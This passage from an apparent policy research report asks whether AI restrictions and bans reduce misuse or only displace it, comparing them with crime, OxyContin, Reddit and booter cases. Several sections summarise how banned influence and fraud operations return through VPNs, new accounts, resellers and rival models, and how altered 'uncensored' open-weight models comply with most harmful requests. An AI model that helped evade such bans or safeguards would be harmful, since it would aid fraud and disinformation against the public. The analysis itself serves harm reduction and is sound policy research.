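These two trends give a simple estimate of how long a restriction can hold back someone who is determined to switch:

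time gained = open-weight lag + wait for an affordable price − time the closed model was already available

Suppose an open-weight model will match a closed one six months after the closed model's release, but the developer finds a problem and restricts the closed model after four months. If users can afford the open model immediately, the restriction delays them by two months. If the open model costs ten times what they can pay, waiting for the price to fall adds about 13 months at the pace of OpenRouter's overall average, or about 33 months at the slower pace of people's own requests. The total delay is then between 15 and 35 months. If the developer finds the problem only after seven months, the restriction doesn't delay users who can afford the open model immediately.

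The subtraction matters because partial restrictions usually come after release, and other developers are catching up during the months it takes to notice a problem. The estimate applies only to people who would switch. Those who give up at the first obstacle may stay away even after a cheap alternative appears.

Models may become affordable sooner than hardware costs suggest, because users can rent them instead of buying hardware. The number of companies offering models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Several often compete to serve the same model, so a user blocked by one can try another. Some people also want the safeguards removed, which takes extra work by them or someone else.

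Open-weight models could also fall further behind if governments intervened. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. If he is right, open-weight models could keep pace in everyday work but fall further behind in hacking. A restriction on advanced hacking would then remain effective for much longer than a restriction on everyday tasks such as writing invoices.

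## Malicious users after bans and closures

Unlike Hugging Face, fraudsters and propagandists rarely publish their reasons for switching models, so outsiders learn about them mainly from the companies that ban them. OpenAI said in the October 2025 edition of its threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Such reports describe in detail what people did with their accounts, but contain much less about what they did after losing them. The exceptions are mostly operations that came back or turned up at another company.

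### Returning under new accounts

In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called Stop News, which used ChatGPT to fill websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the operation's return a year later, when OpenAI found and banned a new set of accounts producing material for the same websites.

The operation had previously used AI-generated pictures unusually often, but by now it made few of them and concentrated on text. The operators may have avoided pictures because the publicity had made their style easy to recognise. The ban may not explain the change, because they could still generate pictures with OpenAI's model and sometimes did. They had also begun to make short videos, using ChatGPT to write the scripts and, in the most elaborate cases, the instructions for a video model. OpenAI could see those requests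 and find matching videos on TikTok. It inferred that another company's tool had made the videos but could not confirm which one.

The operation reached few people. Its main account on X had 172 followers, and its most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation's reach because later research found that the operation's supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fake, so the lower rating doesn't show that the ban worked.

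Other operations got past OpenAI's country blocks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users had connected from Russia through VPNs and promoted a think tank called the International Burke Institute. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Both used VPNs (Antoniuk, 2026). The Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and the Iranian one placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The first of those articles appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI's report. These cases are evidence of how organised groups evade a country block, but they don't show what the groups did after the ban.

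Resellers can move their customers to another account when a developer closes one. Anthropic reports that one proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If Anthropic closed 100 of them a day, closing them all would take more than six months, even if the service opened no new ones.

### Moving to another company's model

The clearest documented case of an actor appearing at two companies is an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and named A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that had used Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. OpenAI presents this as an example of such actors switching between models. The link seems sound, since OpenAI could compare Anthropic's detailed account with its own records. It is less certain that the ban caused the move, because the actor may have used both models all along, with OpenAI noticing first.

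OpenAI called the use of several models at once a growing pattern. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell whether the group went on to automate the work or, if so, which model it used.

A refusal can also send people elsewhere, as in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then searched the internet and found the hashtag mentioned in the progress report, as well as memes that matched its themes.

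OpenAI inferred from this that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports referred to DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the organisation's own machines, so it may have switched to open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the organisation was running these models, and nothing ties them to the planning of this campaign. The organisation had hundreds of staff available, who may have written the plan themselves.

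The campaign achieved little. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and most of the campaign's posts got no reaction. But these results are weak evidence that losing ChatGPT's help mattered. According to the user's own report, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably did more damage. OpenAI also found that AI-generated posts from a single batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, depending largely on the popularity of the account that posted them.

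### What a company can't see

OpenAI learned about the Takaichi campaign only because the user came back to have a report edited. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts, probably of Chinese origin, whose users also revealed how they operated by having ChatGPT edit their work reports. An actor who leaves for good, or moves the paperwork to a private model, no longer supplies this information. OpenAI gave up its best view of what the Takaichi user's organisation did next when it banned that user.

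The companies also choose which cases to publish. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic selected these from a larger group of accounts banned for that reason because it had enough detail to assess their techniques. Someone who asked for malware twice, lost the account and gave up would leave little to analyse, so the published cases probably overrepresent persistent people. If a company banned 1,000 accounts and later recognised five of their owners, the other 995 might have given up, moved to a rival or returned without being noticed. The share who stop (s) could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

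Reports from several companies can fill some of the gaps. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it was only one part of the AI world and welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports for adding to what is known. The A2Z link depended on such sharing. But no company can report what people do with a model on their own computers.

A low number of cases can also be misleading. Anthropic (2026) reports that, with one exception, the misuse it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Tighter safeguards and vetting may have kept malicious users away from the stronger models. But Fable 5 came out only in June and was offline for 19 days, so people had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to catch them.

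OpenAI often says that its models gave attackers nothing they couldn't find elsewhere, as it did about a Russian-speaking group that used several accounts to develop malware. The claim reflects well on OpenAI's safeguards, but if it is true, the ban can't have hindered the group much.

### Altered open-weight models

Someone who wants to avoid bans can download a model that others have already altered to refuse less. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted such models on Hugging Face by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", then excluding models that generate images or speech. By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, or model pages, from 1,303 accounts.

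The count may be too low or too high, because the search would miss an altered model with an innocent name and could include a role-playing model whose maker left its safeguards intact. New releases accelerated most in the second half of 2024. Growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, which Sokhansanj attributes to fewer notable new models to alter.

Hugging Face had recorded about 43.1 million downloads of these altered models, though it had no figures for nearly a tenth of the models. One popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had only slightly fewer, at 38.4 million. The platform publishes only all-time and last-month totals, so the study can't show how downloads rose over time. Models uploaded by five accounts made up about 61% of the downloads. Removing those accounts would make altered models harder for newcomers to find, though others could upload the files again.

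Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on harmful requests, such as writing election disinformation or planning a fraud. A separate AI model graded the answers, with some checking by hand. The altered models complied with 74.1% of requests on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. One unaltered model complied with 41%, so the other four averaged about 13%. Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones. The most common model size in the whole collection was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card.

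These percentages measure how often the models complied, not how capable they were. Vague answers counted as compliance, and nobody checked whether a fraud plan would have worked. Sokhansanj chose the 20 models mainly because they were large and recent, so they don't represent the models people download most. The study also ended before the stronger open-weight models of 2026 came out, and altered versions of those could give much more useful help.

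Downloads are an even poorer measure of harm. A person who runs a model on a rented server may download it again each time the server starts, which inflates the count. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one download. The figures don't distinguish a novelist who wants a violent scene from a fraudster who wants a script. They also don't show whether anyone first tried ChatGPT or Claude and was turned away, so they can't be used to estimate displacement (d).

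### When a deepfake site closes

Displacement is easier to track on forums, because researchers can count posts on the sites where displaced users might go. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a critical service provider. The site had opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum.

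The researchers tracked weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid advertising them. They estimated the expected number of posts using synthetic control, as in the study of Italy's ChatGPT block, but their comparison group was other kinds of pornography on the same site instead of other countries.

To judge whether a gap might be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected. A deepfake section that ranks first out of 27 has moved further from its expected path than any other.

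| Site and section | Weekly posts compared with the estimate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Posts rose well above the estimate in three of the five sections and showed no clear change in the other two. The 4chan result is the least certain, because the board would rank first of ten by chance 10% of the time and the site had been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. But the board's content is highly relevant, because 86% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals, often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

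This is good evidence that neither event caused a visible drop on the surviving sites, but weaker evidence that the events caused the rise. On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a UK online safety deadline on 16 March. Deepfakes may also have been growing for other reasons, such as better image tools. Comparing them with other pornography sections wouldn't correct for that, because better tools would hardly affect those sections.

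The rise also seems too large to come only from users moving between sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that average. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, and some of its silent viewers may have started posting elsewhere, but its regular contributors are unlikely to account for all the growth. Total posting therefore probably didn't fall, though post counts don't capture everything that closed with the site, such as its paid requests and discussions of how to make deepfakes.

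The study can't show whether the law works when authorities enforce it. Its data end in September 2025, and platforms did not have to remove images on request until 19 May 2026. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make these images, found that forum users understood that the law targets those who share the images and the platforms that host them, so people who taught others, promoted tools or requested images carried on. The law may also be hard to enforce on Website A, which offers no way to request removal and whose hosting records point to Belize.

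Companies that host image models were tightening their rules at the same time. Civitai, a model-sharing site long associated with sexual deepfakes, changed its policies on 23 April 2025 because it expected more scrutiny. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not track Civitai's users. Some people who could no longer find a suitable model there may have asked strangers on 4chan to make the image instead, which would have added to the rise in requests. Others could later use Grok, a mainstream service that was still producing sexualised images of real people in early 2026.

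### How much a ban costs

Supporters of bans argue that they set malicious users back, because those users lose time, accounts and often a better tool. Sceptics reply that capable actors just change supplier. In the documented cases, organised groups usually carry on, as the sceptics claim, but having to stop for a while may still reduce the harm they do.

If an operation runs for T days before each ban and then needs r days to resume, bans keep it idle for this share of the time:

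r / (T + r)

An operation that runs for 60 days between bans and takes three days to return is idle for about 5% of the time. If the company caught it after 10 days instead, that share would rise to 23%. If returning also took 10 days because other companies recognised the operators, it would rise to 50%. OpenAI shares identifying details with industry partners when it bans such groups, which could lengthen the time they take to return. For customers of a reseller with thousands of spare accounts, that time is close to zero.

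Even a short interruption can be worthwhile when the harm is large and continuous. OpenAI banned a group, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot built on OpenAI's API posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing victims for money. The scammers' messages suggested that they were taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. If they took $3,000 a day and needed three days to rebuild the chatbot on another model, the ban would have saved victims $9,000, provided the scammers didn't make up the loss later.

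How much a group loses after a ban depends on what it used the model for. Most of the activity in OpenAI's reports was translating, editing and fixing ordinary code. Rivals' models and many open-weight models would do the same work without a jailbreak. For this kind of use, the sceptics are probably right about organised groups, whose operations also depended on much more than AI. Antoniuk notes that much of what the Russian research centre published was apparently original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Losing ChatGPT would have left most of that operation intact.

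The case for bans is stronger when only the best closed models can do a task, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected software. A hacker banned from such a model might have to wait months for an open-weight equivalent. Bans also harm honest users much less than blocking a whole subject does. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them, so a filter that blocked all discussion of scams could leave more people exposed to fraud.

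Neither side can say much about the many banned users who never appear in a threat report. Companies could learn more by matching new accounts to banned ones through payment details, devices and writing habits, then publishing how many people returned and how long it took them. These figures would give a minimum for w and a direct estimate of r, but they would leave out people who moved to another company.

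## Displacement measured in crime, drugs and online platforms

When an AI company bans a fraudster, it can't count what that person later steals with someone else's model. Researchers in some older fields have more complete records. Death records include overdoses from every drug, and police records include burglaries on every street, so researchers can check whether a restriction reduced the total or only moved it. Most of the evidence on AI doesn't measure this net effect.

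### Why much crime does not move

Critics of crime prevention often object, as critics of AI restrictions do, that offenders will choose another target if one is protected. The objection usually concerns situational prevention, which Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, describe as lasting changes to the environment that reduce the opportunities for a specific crime and make it seem riskier. Fences and better locks are examples. Sometimes the opposite of displacement happens, and crime also falls in places the measure did not cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits.

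Suppose a housing estate fits better locks and has 40 fewer burglaries a year. If the neighbouring streets have 10 more, displacement has offset a quarter of the reduction and the total falls by 30. If they have 10 fewer, the total falls by 50. An evaluation of the estate alone would show a fall of 40 in both cases.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which contained 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion of benefits in 27%. When displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police.

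The 26% is a share of checks, so it doesn't mean that 26% of the prevented crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and it recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Only about half of the available evaluations had tested for either effect. Those that did could have missed some displacement, since a study that measures crime only in neighbouring streets won't detect burglars who move across town or switch to fraud.

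Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) point out in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* that older reviews were also purely descriptive and often had to accept each study's own statement about whether displacement had occurred. Still, a large programme produced similar evidence. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* is a national evaluation of the crime work in the New Deal for Communities, a programme for deprived English neighbourhoods. It found virtually no displacement around the programme's areas and fairly widespread benefits nearby.

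So much crime stays prevented partly because it depends on a particular opportunity. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (European Crime Prevention Network, 2022) gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. If the owners add fences, good locks and automatic lights, many offenders will give up instead of looking for another target. A thief who knew which warehouse was unguarded would have to find another one and learn its routines, and might be caught while doing so. Diffusion may occur because offenders don't know exactly where the new protection ends, so they avoid the surrounding streets as well.

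### Britain's change of household gas

Criminologists have used suicide in Britain as evidence that removing an opportunity can reduce the total, in this case the number of suicides. Suicide is a hard test of this because people with a much stronger motive than a passing thief might be expected to find another way.

Britain's household gas became less toxic after 1963. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, attributed the fall in the United Kingdom's suicide rate between 1962 and 1971 to this change. The rate fell although unemployment was rising, contrary to both Britain's earlier experience and recent trends in other developed countries. Suicides by all other methods still correlated closely with unemployment (0.88 between 1955 and 1980).

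Many people who would have used gas evidently did not turn to another method, because otherwise the change could not have lowered the total number of suicides. A suicidal crisis can pass, so an obstacle that only delays an attempt may save a life.

The correlation with unemployment does not rule out some displacement, because unemployment and the use of other methods could have risen together for different reasons. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, examined Scotland and the Netherlands, where the change of gas seemed to have had less effect than in England and Wales. They concluded that the change had reduced suicides there too, but that an unrelated rise in other methods had hidden the fall. This is plausible but hard to prove from national totals, where an unrelated rise can look much like displacement. The case for England and Wales is stronger because the overall suicide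 rate declined.

### OxyContin and heroin

The reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin is the closest match to removing one feature from an AI model, because the drug stayed on sale for its intended use. Each pill released the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed it got the whole dose at once. In April 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped sending the old one to pharmacies. Patients who took the pill as directed got the same pain relief as before.

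People could still swallow more OxyContin than their doctor had prescribed, and websites described ways to defeat the drug's new design, though these probably took too much time for most users. Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, which was a success for the company if only its own product is counted.

Heroin deaths, however, more than tripled over the same four years, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The new pill reached the whole country at once, so no state could serve as an unaffected comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare, since the change should have mattered more where misuse was common. Heroin deaths followed almost the same path in both groups before 2010, but rose much faster in the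 high-misuse states starting the year after the change. For each percentage point that the new pill cut from the rate of OxyContin misuse, there were 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

The result held when Alpert and colleagues controlled for the limits many states were placing on opioid prescriptions at the time, which could otherwise have explained it. It also held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down hard on clinics that sold prescriptions. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Some researchers object that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also find a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but it can't explain the sharp break in 2010. They estimate that the new pill may account for as much as 80% of the increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

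They found no effect on total overdose deaths, because changes in deaths from heroin and from other opioids largely cancelled out. This result is less certain than the one for heroin. Deaths from other opioids had already been growing faster in the high-misuse states, which makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without the new pill.

But Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different design in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They looked for breaks in trends and found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths grew more in places where people had already had more access to heroin and opioids. Combined heroin and opioid deaths did not fall, and Evans and colleagues describe a heroin death as replacing each opioid death prevented.

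Even if only a minority of misusers switched to heroin, they could have offset the fall in OxyContin deaths, because heroin is deadlier. Suppose 40 people stop misusing OxyContin, and 30 of them use nothing else while 10 take up heroin. If heroin is four times as deadly, those 10 people account for as many deaths as all 40 did before. Alpert and colleagues had no data on how many people used heroin, so they could not tell whether a few people switched and faced a very high risk or more people switched and faced a lower one.

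Cicero and Ellis, as summarised by Alpert and colleagues, asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new pill. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had moved to heroin. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs altogether. This evidence is suggestive, because the survey was small and covered people in treatment programmes, who were probably more dependent than the average misuser.

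Neither study of deaths can show the new pill's full effect. Because it was harder to crush, it may have kept some people from ever starting to misuse OxyContin, and that benefit would take years to appear in death records. But the change also took a drug away from people who were already dependent, and it did not reduce their need for one.

### Smaller but angrier communities

Websites keep detailed records of what people do after a ban, but these usually measure activity rather than harm. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, forced out two large communities whose members then built their own websites. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and critics denounced it as racist and sexist. Members of r/Incels believed that their looks doomed them to rejection by women. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020)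 compared 120 days of posts on Reddit with 120 days of posts on the new websites.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | Down 55% | Down 73% |
| Posts per active user per day | Up 31% | Up 123% |
| Share of toxic posts about the community's usual targets | Up 42% | No significant change |

The percentages compare the sudden change at the move with each community's earlier average. Posts per user rose because casual members dropped out, not because the ban energised a hard core. The researchers followed people who kept the same username, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after the move, by about 43% and 31% respectively. The most active quarter of them cut their posting by about three-quarters.

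People with matching usernames became about 32% more toxic, as scored by an automated tool, so a change in who was posting doesn't fully explain the increase in toxicity among r/The_Donald's members. The number of toxic posts probably still fell. Total posts fell by 55% while the toxic share rose by 42%, which would mean about 36% fewer toxic posts if posts about the community's usual targets, such as Democrats, declined in line with all posts.

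We don't know whether this reduced harm outside the websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a smaller but more extreme community is an improvement, and one violent member could matter more than thousands of posts. They also tracked only the official successor sites. Some members of r/Incels reportedly moved to another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, so total activity fell by less than the table suggests.

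The two communities also had different amounts of time to prepare. Reddit hid r/The_Donald from its search results in June 2019, and the moderators responded by building a backup site and advertising it on the forum. They had eight months before Reddit stopped most members from posting. r/Incels had two weeks between a similar warning and its ban, and lost a larger share of its posts. Two cases can't show that the extra time made the difference, but a community is easier to keep together when it has a site ready to move to.

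Both communities also attracted fewer new members after leaving Reddit, where millions of people could find them by chance. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend acting before a community is large enough to support its own website.

### Age checks that most users got around

The measured share of people who stopped was much lower when US states began requiring age checks on pornography sites. Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states have since passed similar ones. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states instead of checking their ages. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

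In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) used Google searches to estimate how people responded to state age-verification laws. They compared each state that had a law with a synthetic control built from states without one. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. In a 2025 version of the study, Lang and colleagues interpreted this as people adapting mainly by moving to sites that did not check ages.

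Search data can't answer that question. Google reports interest in each term relative to that term's own peak, so one can't add the percentages for different terms. Someone who uses a VPN every day may also have searched for it only once, so search interest doesn't measure use. The search data from Italy's ChatGPT block has the same problem.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had better data, from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company track their browsing. The company knew where each owner lived, so a VPN could not disguise the location. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites.

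| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| Was no longer spent on pornography sites | 10 |

The laws could not in practice reach half of the time from the start. Of the 50 hours on restricted sites, about 60% continued through workarounds, 20% moved to other sites and 20% stopped. These are direct estimates of w, d and s from the harm formula, measured in hours instead of people. If an hour does the same harm on any site, leakage was about 80%. Workarounds accounted for three times as many hours as displacement, contrary to what the search data had suggested.

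Brown, Davis and Pope found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25, although critics had warned that users would end up on more dangerous sites. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, which people already knew.

The data exclude private browsing, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The study also followed each state for only about two months after its block. More importantly, the laws aim to protect children, but the study tracked adults. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, so teenagers might be hard to keep out too. But the decline on home computers was larger in households with children, which suggests the opposite.

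We can't use these figures to estimate how many teenagers will get around Character.AI's age limit, because a VPN disguises a person's location, not their age. Pornhub's owner advocates checking age on the device itself. That would make VPNs less useful for accessing pornography too, but people could still switch to sites that ignore the law.

### Attack services that returned within days

Takedowns of illegal services show how the effect of a restriction can fade. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks to customers with little technical skill, often for about $20 a month.

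In December 2022, police in several countries seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined records of visits to the seized sites with four datasets on attacks. Just over half of the seized booters came back, typically within a day, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks.

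In May 2023, police seized the web addresses of 11 booters, most of which had already lost addresses to seizures the previous December. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks did not clearly change. The less committed operators had probably left after the first seizures, and those who remained knew how to recover.

The number of attacks recovered, although the old sites did not regain their visitors. Two large booters had survived both rounds, and they accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported. New small booters also appeared. Customers may have moved to the surviving or new booters, or found other ways to attack. A company that judged a restriction by traffic to the blocked service would have wrongly concluded that the restriction had lasting success.

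A 20–40% drop in attacks over six weeks prevents at most about one to two and a half normal weeks' worth of attacks. Even that may be an overestimate, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary fall in attack traffic after an earlier operation, the FBI's seizure of 15 booter sites in December 2018.

A cheaper measure aimed at customers may have worked for longer. From December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and that attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers wrongly believed that using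 a booter was legal, which a warning could correct but closing one supplier could not.

### What decides whether the total falls

Demand in these cases differed in duration as well as strength. A suicidal crisis is intense, but it can pass before someone finds another method. Opioid dependence continues, so a person who can't crush a pill today will need a drug again tomorrow. A restriction that only causes delay is much more useful against a short-lived motive than a lasting one.

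Displacement also depended on the quality of the substitute. XVideos offered nearly the same free videos as Pornhub, and different booters offered much the same attacks. The websites that replaced the Reddit forums had the same topics and many of the same people, but they lacked Reddit's supply of newcomers, and casual members apparently did not think they were worth the trouble.

How much trouble people will take depends on what they expect to gain. Setting up a VPN takes a few minutes and works for every later visit, which helps explain why so many Pornhub users did it. Defeating the new OxyContin pill took so much work each time that some dependent users apparently found it easier to buy an illegal drug. Blocking workarounds effectively can therefore increase displacement.

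Displacement is dangerous when people move to something worse than what was restricted. Evans and colleagues conclude that the benefits of a drug designed to deter abuse are "easily undone" when substitutes are readily available. In this case, the substitute's danger mattered as much as its availability. If people had switched to something no deadlier than OxyContin, deaths would have fallen as long as some misusers stopped. With the age-check laws, most of the activity continued, but there was little sign that it had moved anywhere worse.

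| Restriction | Main alternative | Effort to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks, fences and lighting | Another target | New planning and new risks | Crime usually fell overall |
| Less toxic household gas | Another method | Enough to deter many people | Suicides fell in England and Wales |
| Crush-resistant OxyContin | Heroin, which is deadlier | Low enough for many dependent users | No measurable fall in overdose deaths |
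| Reddit bans | A separate website | Low, but with a smaller audience | Fewer posts, more toxic in one community |
| Age checks on pornography | A VPN or a similar site | Very low | About 10% less time on the top sites |
| Seizure of DDoS services | A new or surviving service | Low | Fewer attacks for about six weeks |

By these standards, a casual user who asks a chatbot for a fraudulent invoice resembles the opportunistic thief, while Victor is closer to a regular booter customer. Someone who depends on a flattering companion chatbot is more like the OxyContin users, because the need remains after the product changes. Before removing such a feature, a developer should look carefully at where these dependent users are likely to go.

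### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A burglar who learns to open one lock still has to break into each house, whereas one person can remove an AI model's safeguards and share the modified model with thousands of others. The effort of switching may therefore be high in the first week after a restriction and close to zero a month later. For harms that an open-weight model can already cause, the low displacement found in crime studies is a poor forecast.

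Substitutes also improve faster in AI. An open-weight model may match today's restricted one within months, whereas a warehouse across town will probably be no easier to rob next year. The studies of Reddit and pornography sites followed users for about four months and two months, respectively, after the restriction. A study that short could correctly find that few people had left a restricted AI model, but be out of date by publication because a better alternative had come out.

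When Purdue changed its pill, users could switch to heroin, which was already widely available. Attackers have no such substitute for tasks that only the best closed models can do. Until the alternatives catch up, restricting those models may achieve more than the experience with drugs suggests.

Diffusion of benefits may be harder to reproduce with AI. An offender who sees a new street camera may wonder whether there are others nearby. A user refused by one chatbot can test the next in seconds and at no risk, so uncertainty about where the protection ends won't last long. Benefits could still spread if users believed that AI companies shared information about banned accounts, since a ban at one company might then make them more cautious at the others. The British advertisements suggest that such beliefs can affect behaviour, at least while the reminders of risk continue.
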